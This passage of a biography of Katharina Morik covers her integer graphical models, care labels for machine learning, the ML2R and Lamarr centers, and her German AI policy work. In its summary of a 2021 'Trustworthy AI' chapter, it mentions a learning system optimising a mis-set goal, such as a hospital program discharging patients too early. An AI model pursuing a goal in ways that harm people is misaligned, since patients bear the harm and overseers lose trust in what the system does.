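Piatkowski and colleagues solved the problem by sending only the approximate length of each number in binary digits. The node can then multiply powers of 2 by adding their exponents, and it keeps the largest exponent instead of summing over states. In the example, the exact totals are 8 + 2 = 10 for "map off" and 2 + 4 = 6 for "map on", so the map is on with probability 6/16, or 0.375. The approximation keeps only the larger term of each sum, 8 and 4, and gives 4/12, or 0.333. The error tends to grow with the number of states and neighbors a node has, because more terms can be dropped.

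Learning also uses bit lengths in place of logarithms. The exact weight for a state is the logarithm of its relative frequency in the data. The integer method approximates it by subtracting the bit length of the total number of examples from the bit length of the state's count. If a state occurs in 300 of 1,000 examples, the bit lengths are 9 and 10, so the weight is −1 instead of the exact −1.74. The program then adds a constant to all weights to make them non-negative, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Finally, it rescales the weights to the range from 0 to K, which can introduce a further error.

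How much this saves depends on the processor. According to Morik's slides, adding two fractional numbers takes three clock cycles on an Intel Sandy Bridge processor and eight on the ARM11 in an early Raspberry Pi, while adding whole numbers takes one cycle on both. In the 2014 tests, the integer model was 2.34 times as fast as the ordinary one on the Intel machine and 2.56 times as fast on the Raspberry Pi, both of which have floating-point units. On an ultra-low-power device, Piatkowski found that one round of messages in a chain with 15 edges took 19.0 milliseconds with integers and 1,156.2 milliseconds with ordinary belief propagation, a factor of about 61. These tests measured time, and the team inferred the energy savings from the lower number of clock cycles.

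The models also use less memory. A weight from 0 to 6 fits into three bits, while a double-precision number takes 64, so the model shrinks by a factor of about 21. Weights up to 8 require four bits, which reduces the factor to 16, although the 2014 paper gives 20 for both.

The best evidence of the integer model's accuracy comes from a test of marking phrases in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The team trained it on 8,936 sentences and tested it on 2,012. Averaged over 22 labels, it lost less than 1% in both precision (the share of marked phrases that were right) and recall (the share of actual phrases it found). It did badly with K = 2 but came close to the ordinary model with K = 4 and K = 6.

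SFB 876 called integer models almost as expressive as ordinary ones. In tests on artificial data, however, the ordinary model found the most likely state almost every time, while the accuracy of the integer model fell as the graphs grew. The comparison favored the ordinary model, though, because the team had used ordinary belief propagation to generate the correct answers. According to the abstract of the 2016 article, hard cases with a large error exist, but on real data the integer models achieved qualitatively the same results. Anyone who wants to use an integer model still has to test whether their problem is a hard case.

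Later work applied the integer models to devices that learn from their own data. In *Resource-Constrained On-Device Learning by Dynamic Averaging*, Heppe, Kamp and colleagues (2020) trained the models on the devices themselves. *Generative Machine Learning for Resource-Aware 5G and IoT Systems* used them to predict a device's energy consumption and detect faults. More recent papers take other approaches to the same problem. *Hardware-efficient tractable probabilistic inference for TinyML Neurosymbolic AI applications* (2025) also targets cheap microcontrollers but uses probabilistic circuits, a class of models that can give exact answers quickly. *AIA* (2026) presents a special chip that estimates probabilities in Markov random fields and other models by random sampling. The integer models need no special chip, but their answers are approximate and the error varies from problem to problem.

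### Traffic, telescopes and medicine

Besides fractional numbers, a graphical model needs memory for weights that change over time. A model of city traffic needs a weight for every street and every time of day, but most of these weights barely change from one half hour to the next. Piatkowski, Lee and Morik therefore stored the changes. If a weight is 2 for six time steps and then rises to 3, the program represents it as 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and can skip the zeros. During training, a penalty on small changes pushes more of them to exactly zero. In Piatkowski's tests, this reduced the memory for a chain-shaped model to about a twenty-first of its original size. A standard penalty on the weights themselves reduced it to a seventeenth, so storing changes saved a further 18%.

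In a talk, Morik reported how such a model performed in Dublin, where 966 sensors sent traffic counts every six minutes. The team sorted the counts into six levels and divided the day into 48 half hours. Given the traffic at 1 p.m. on a Friday, the model predicted the level at every sensor for the rest of the day. On five Fridays in March, it chose the right level in 21,258 of 27,216 cases, or 78%. Always choosing the most common level would have been right about half the time. A route planner then used the predictions.

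The physics projects had too much data. Morik's group worked with Rhode's on telescopes on La Palma that produce about a terabyte of data a day. The telescopes look for high-energy gamma rays, but they also record hadrons, other particles that leave similar traces. There are about 1,000 hadrons for every gamma ray, so a classifier that mistook only 1% of them for gamma rays would produce ten false detections for each real one. Nobody can label the real recordings by hand, so the team trained the classifier on simulated ones.

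TU Dortmund University names two other applications among the center's main successes. IceCube is a detector in the ice at the South Pole that records flashes of light from neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. The university reports that a new method combining deep learning with probability theory allowed researchers to observe astronomical events much more precisely. The center also worked on neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer that sometimes disappears without chemotherapy. The university reports significant progress on genetic patterns that predict a patient's chance of surviving without chemotherapy. A reliable prediction could spare some children a harsh treatment, but an error could leave a child without treatment they need. The university's article gives no error rates or patient numbers, and no figure for the gain in precision at IceCube.

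*Lessons from Resource-aware Machine Learning for Healthcare*, an interview with Morik in the German AI journal *Künstliche Intelligenz*, is also about medicine. The interviewers, Braun and Möller (2024), describe the center as the culmination of her work.

### Care labels

Experts using MOBAL, Morik's system of the early 1990s, came to understand a model by helping to build it. Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues write in *Yes we care!* (2022) that this approach does not scale to everyone affected by a learning system. Many people want to use a learned model as they use a washing machine, relying on guaranteed properties without studying how it works. The team designed a care label for these users, named after the tags in clothes, with ratings from A to D like those on European energy labels.

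The upper part of the label rates a method's theoretical guarantees, which hold on any computer. It has five categories: expressivity (the range of questions the method can answer), usability, reliability, runtime and memory. Experts check each category against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the results are exact. For Markov random fields, ten experts decided the ratings by majority vote, with ties going in the method's favor. They rated each component of a method separately, and the method as a whole usually receives the worst of these ratings.

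The lower part describes one program on one computer. A test program runs it on artificial data with known properties, gives it a check mark if the results agree with the theory, and measures its runtime, memory and energy use. The team compared two ways of computing probabilities in a Markov random field, loopy belief propagation and the junction tree algorithm. Loopy belief propagation sends messages around a graph with cycles, and its answers are generally not guaranteed to be correct. The junction tree algorithm merges nodes into clusters until no cycles remain, and its answers are exact. The measurements below are for a grid of 14 by 14 yes-or-no variables.

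| | Junction tree | Loopy belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | A | A |
| Usability | B | C |
| Reliability | A | D |
| Runtime, in theory | D | B |
| Memory, in theory | D | B |
| Reliability test | passed | failed on most data sets |
| Measured runtime | 9.86 s | 0.0006 s |
| Measured memory | 157 MB | 77 MB |
| Measured energy | 417 joules | 0.02 joules |

Computing the exact answer used about 20,000 times as much energy. The largest cluster on this grid contains at least 15 variables, so its table needs at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 entries, and each additional variable doubles that number.

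To test the runtime, the team ran both algorithms on grids from 2 by 2 to 15 by 15 and checked which type of curve best fitted the measurements. Both received the check mark, including the junction tree, which was rated D. The mark means that the runtime grows as theory predicts, but a buyer could easily think it means the algorithm is fast.

The reliability test compares the program's probabilities with the true ones. In the 2021 version, the junction tree algorithm itself computed the true values. If the same code produced both sets of values, the test could not detect an error in it.

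Morik and colleagues found no theoretical bounds that distinguish one type of neural network from another, so they instead labeled individual trained networks and ranked four of them against each other. MobileNetV3 received a D for training energy because it used the most of the four, and it might have received a better grade if compared with other networks. ResNet-18 got Cs and Ds in tests on distorted images, and the team advised against using it where safety is at stake.

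Morik and colleagues present the 2022 framework as a proof of concept. Experts must write the criteria and tests for each method by hand, and other kinds of model, such as neural networks, need different ones. The team hopes to generate tests automatically from published papers, but calls this a very long-term goal. The labels for methods leave out accuracy because it depends on the data. Although the label is meant for people without technical knowledge, neither paper reports a trial with such users.

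In a later book chapter, *Resource-Aware Machine Learning*, Morik (2025) went further and argued that the choice of a model should now depend on low resource consumption because of the environmental impact of computing. She called for measurements that let users compare models easily. Choosing among the four image classifiers by energy alone would favor AlexNet, which used the least energy for training and for each prediction but was the least accurate. A user would first have to decide how many errors are acceptable, and then choose the model with the lowest consumption among those that meet that limit.

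## ML2R, the Lamarr Institute, policy views and honours

In 2018, with four years of SFB 876 still to run, Morik became joint head of a second research center, the Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr (ML2R). It brought together TU Dortmund, the University of Bonn and two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organization for applied research. The institutes were IAIS in Sankt Augustin, which works on data analysis, and IML in Dortmund, which works on logistics. Her co-head was her former doctoral student Stefan Wrobel, who directed IAIS and held a chair in Bonn. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Spreading Machine Learning* (2018) announced the launch on October 8, with funding from the federal research ministry for an initial four years.

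ML2R began with three research areas. Human-oriented machine learning covered methods whose decisions people can understand, trace and check. Machine learning with restricted resources continued the work of SFB 876 on small devices. In the third area, machine learning with complex knowledge, researchers aimed to build logical knowledge into learning systems to get reliable results even from small data sets. The center later added quantum computing.

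The quantum work shows how Morik's concern with energy carried over. Many learning problems amount to choosing 0 or 1 for each of a set of variables so as to minimize

Σ Qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

where Qᵢⱼ is a cost, or a benefit if negative, that counts only when xᵢ and xⱼ are both 1. Suppose that choosing the first variable brings a benefit of 3, choosing the second brings 2, and choosing both adds a cost of 4. The best choice is then the first variable alone, with a total of −3, because both together give only −1. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. The Canadian company D-Wave builds quantum computers specifically for such problems. But in ML2R's *Bericht 08/2020* (2020), an activity report, the center wrote that D-Wave's 2000Q could not handle more than 64 variables if all of them interact.

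ML2R researchers therefore built their own solver on a reprogrammable chip. It runs an evolutionary search, the method Morik and Mierswa had used on audio data, and adjusts how much it changes at a time. The solver handled 2,048 variables in a few seconds on less than 10 watts, while the D-Wave machine's cooling alone takes 25 kilowatts. Morik co-wrote a 2019 paper on the approach with Mücke and Piatkowski. But an evolutionary search can miss the best solution, and the activity report does not compare the quality of the two machines' answers.

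By August 2020 ML2R had 32 researchers. In December 2019 the ministry had approved another €8 million to last until the end of 2022 and pay for up to 25 more researchers. Staff had held 42 talks with companies, including Deutsche Telekom and the machine maker KraussMaffei, and were preparing prototypes that extract information from invoices, annual reports and court rulings. The forklift manufacturer KION endowed a professorship in Dortmund. The activity report does not include the number of systems in daily use.

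### Coordinating the German centers

ML2R was one of several such centers. In September 2018 the research minister, Anja Karliczek, asked Morik to coordinate them, and Morik ran the network's office from TU Dortmund. The network grew to six members: ML2R, the centers in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen and Dresden/Leipzig, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), founded in 1988. Humboldt Kosmos (2020), the magazine of a foundation for international research exchange, describes Morik as coordinator of all six and organizer of the cooperation with France.

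The Lamarr Institute makes the larger claim that Morik "initiated the establishment" of the five newer centers, which the other accounts don't support. Fraunhofer IAIS's launch announcement for ML2R, the center she headed, credits the ministry with initiating it and quotes Karliczek as pleased that "we" had been able to establish it as one of four hubs. According to *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, from the German science news service idw, the ministry had funded a forerunner of the Berlin center since 2014. The government's AI strategy of November 2018, quoted in Bitkom's *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020), called regional competence centers a path the government had already taken. Morik may have advised the ministry or pressed for the centers before 2018, but the role several sources document is coordinator.

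Her French counterpart was Bertrand Braunschweig of Inria, France's national computer science institute. In September 2019 the two brought the German and French centers together in Würzburg, alongside the ECML PKDD conference. The following month, ministers of both countries signed a roadmap for AI research in Toulouse, and the two research ministers later signed a declaration of intent. ML2R's *Deutschland und Frankreich unterzeichnen Joint Declaration of Intent* (2020) credits Morik with a major part in shaping that declaration, though ML2R was her own center. A call for joint research projects was still in preparation in August 2020.

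### The case for permanent centers

In *Status quo der KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, Morik explained why she thought Germany needed such centers. She wrote the essay for Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network of the research ministry. She and the Berlin computer scientist Volker Markl co-headed one of the platform's working groups. Karliczek, whose ministry paid for the centers, co-chaired the platform. Morik led one of the centers that stood to gain, so the essay is partly a funding appeal.

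Morik starts from Germany's shortage of professorships in machine learning. German AI research had at first concentrated on classical problem solving. Germany ranked sixth in the world for the number of AI publications, both in 2018 and on average since 1996, and third for citations, behind the United States and Britain. But these rankings cover AI as a whole, so they do not show how far behind Germany was in machine learning. The shortage matters beyond research, because professors also train the people who use AI in companies and those who teach it in schools. In her March 2020 magazine article *Wie erreichen wir in Deutschland KI-Exzellenz?*, Morik (2020) counted 543 advertised German jobs for machine learning experts in February alone.

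Morik wanted to address the shortage of professors by concentrating new posts rather than spreading them across the country, because she held that scientific progress requires a critical mass of excellent researchers in one place. Machine learning has many specialties and draws on statistics, databases, software development, algorithms, computer architecture and electrical engineering. In the magazine article, she says American and Chinese sites have about 20 AI professorships each. She ends the essay by saying that AI research by individuals is no longer productive.

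Much of the argument depends on this step, which has the least evidence behind it. Morik names none of the American or Chinese sites and gives no source for the figure. Even if the figure is right, a famous department's size may be a result of its success rather than the cause. ML2R itself fitted the idea of one place only loosely, since Dortmund and Bonn are some 90 kilometers apart.

She then argues that temporary grants are not enough. She attributes Germany's early lead in AI to lasting support for the DFKI and for institutes such as those of the Fraunhofer and Max Planck societies. The five newer centers had a budget of about €64 million for 2019 to 2022, or €3.2 million per center per year. Karliczek had promised to double it. But even a larger temporary grant makes it hard to offer permanent chairs, which Morik wanted most. In February 2020 she took the demand to French and German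 members of parliament, telling them that the German centers still lacked the permanence they needed to plan for the long term, according to ML2R's *Katharina Morik gives keynote speech in Strasbourg* (2020).

Because of the competition with China and the United States, Morik called for sustained investment coordinated among European countries, and she considered France the natural partner. The two governments had similar aims, and researchers from both countries had built up the European machine learning conference together. She proposed that the two countries exchange scientists, compare curricula and help each other with computing capacity. These proposals fit awkwardly with the idea of critical mass, since a researcher in Grenoble does not add to the number in Dortmund, but cooperation could still give each site access to people and machines that it lacks.

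Favoring a few sites could leave other universities behind. In the magazine article, Morik answers that professorships cannot be distributed equally because there are not yet enough excellent candidates. In the essay, she adds that the centers should work with nearby universities and companies, and that the long-term goal is to establish machine learning at almost every German university. Reaching that goal depends on how many people trained at the centers go on to build groups elsewhere, and Morik proposes no target or date for that.

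Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, raised a different objection in its 2020 paper on the government's plan for 100 new AI professorships, arguing that Germany would need more than additional professorships to compete at the top. Morik's proposals partly address this objection, since she also asked for more training at every level from school to university, links between each center and nearby companies, and lighter duties for professors with strong research.

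### From ML2R to the Lamarr Institute

The government adopted the main demand. An international panel evaluated the five university centers in 2021, and they became permanent institutions in July 2022. The federal and state governments promised them up to €100 million a year in total, according to TU Dortmund University's *AI Competence Center Receives Permanent Funding*. The original budget had been €16 million a year, or €32 million after the promised doubling. DFKI, which the government counted as the sixth center in an answer to the Bundestag, had separate funding. Morik had argued for this result, but other centers wanted it too, and the government presented it as a continuation of its 2018 strategy. No source traces the decision to her essay or speeches.

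ML2R became the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, named after the Austrian-American inventor Hedy Lamarr, partly to signal support for women in computer science. Morik described the institute's program as "Triangular AI", meaning systems that use knowledge and context as well as data. At the opening on September 29, 2022, she said that its focus on resource-aware learning distinguished it from other institutes.

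When the institute opened, the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia were providing about €126 million, initially until 2028, according to TU Dortmund University's *Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Inaugurated*. idw reported that the centers would receive between €19.2 million and €22 million a year from 2023. If the €126 million covers the six years from 2023 to 2028, it comes to €21 million a year, which falls within that range and is more than six times what a center had received on average under the original budget. The money was to pay for up to eleven new professorships, in addition to 32 professors already at the two universities. Together they would make a group about twice the size of the foreign sites Morik had cited, though again across two cities.

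The Lamarr Institute calls Morik its founding director. She served briefly as one of four directors, alongside Wrobel, Christian Bauckhage of Bonn and Fraunhofer IAIS, and Michael ten Hompel of Fraunhofer IML. After she retired, ten Hompel represented TU Dortmund on the board until the software engineer Jakob Rehof joined it on April 1, 2024. Rehof also took over the research area for trustworthy AI, the institute reported when he was appointed. As of December 2026, the directors are Bauckhage, Rehof, Wrobel and Alice Kirchheim, and the institute lists Morik and ten Hompel as directors emeritus.

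The funding plan appears unchanged, as the University of Bonn (2025) gave the same total of about €126 million by 2028. The federal share now comes from the research ministry under its new name, the Ministry of Research, Technology and Space. The institute is also one of the foundations for a new regional unit that eight institutions in North Rhine-Westphalia set up within ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, later took over the scientific committee of the national network of centers.

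### Trustworthy AI and the question of risk

Morik wanted European AI research to distinguish itself by more than size. In the essay, she describes the challenge from China and the United States as developing trustworthy, human-oriented AI that links basic research to practical use. She calls this the special profile of European AI research and writes that it could become a competitive advantage. She offers no evidence that customers would choose such systems or pay more for them.

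The essay does not define "trustworthy", but Morik and Wrobel come close to a definition in their joint foreword to the ML2R activity report. They quote Alan Turing's 1950 remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it. Their answer is to prove limits on a method's errors, fairness, robustness and resource use. The proofs should cover both the algorithm and the program that runs it on a particular computer. Because such proofs are still difficult, they add experiments, such as benchmark tests and tools for examining a learned model. Trust then rests on proved or measured properties, which is also the idea behind the care labels.

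In the magazine article, Morik gives the whole-number graphical models from SFB 876 as an example because their approximation has proven guarantees. These guarantees limit the error, but it may still be large. She also says that energy-saving algorithms are urgently needed.

At ML2R, "human-oriented" meant that people should be able to follow a system's decisions and that the system should learn from their feedback. In one project, researchers trained neural networks to find relations between things mentioned in texts, a task for which labeled examples are scarce. An expert's feedback while the program was running improved the results. Unlike MOBAL's users, the expert could not read and edit what the program had learned.

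The 2021 book chapter *Trustworthy AI* goes further, but it presents the joint views of Morik and her co-authors Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum, Michael Fisher, Fosca Giannotti, Stuart Russell and Karen Yeung. The book grew out of the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, an October 2019 meeting in Paris that Morik had helped to organize. The seven warn that machine learning methods are opaque, prone to bias and sometimes wrong, and that the goals a learning system optimizes may not match the values that led people to set them. A hospital program told to shorten stays, for instance, could discharge patients too early. They call for transparency, verification, explanations, security and robustness, so that institutions can govern AI in line with human rights. The concern about mismatched goals is a long-standing theme of Russell's work, and the chapter does not show how much weight Morik gives it.

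She has said little under her own name about regulation or risks from advanced AI. Her essay mentions law only when listing the contents of the Franco-German roadmap, which include a common approach to legal questions and technical standards. In June 2022 she spoke at a public event on the opportunities and risks of AI. In the invitation, idw's *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2022), the organizers asked how to keep AI from perpetuating injustices of gender, origin or language. The risk she has written about most clearly is the environmental impact of computing. She has not taken a public position on whether more capable systems could escape human control, so her view on this is not known.

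### Honours and retirement

Morik became a member of acatech, the National Academy of Science and Engineering, in 2015. The academy advises government and the public on technology, and its members elect new ones for their scientific achievements. In 2016 she joined the North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences, Humanities and the Arts in Düsseldorf, which also elects its own members. Neither honor is specific to AI. In October 2019 she organized a day of talks on machine learning at the Düsseldorf academy.

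The German Informatics Society made her a fellow in 2019, a title it gives to members for outstanding service to computer science. ML2R reports that the society recognized her as a pioneer of machine learning. She had founded the society's machine learning section three decades earlier.

In the same year the society ran a project called #KI50, which picked ten influential people and ten important technologies from the history of German AI. The people included Wrobel, and the technologies included RapidMiner, which had begun at Morik's chair. When ML2R announced the results in July 2019, it mentioned both but not Morik. She was one of ML2R's two heads, and it would hardly have left her out if she had been chosen, so she was very probably not on the list.

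In late 2022, TU Dortmund University announced that Morik would retire at the end of the year, after 31 years there, but the Lamarr Institute's profile of her gives 2023 as the year she retired. Most likely, her last day of service was December 31, 2022, and her retirement began the next day, although the university was describing a plan and the institute was writing afterward.
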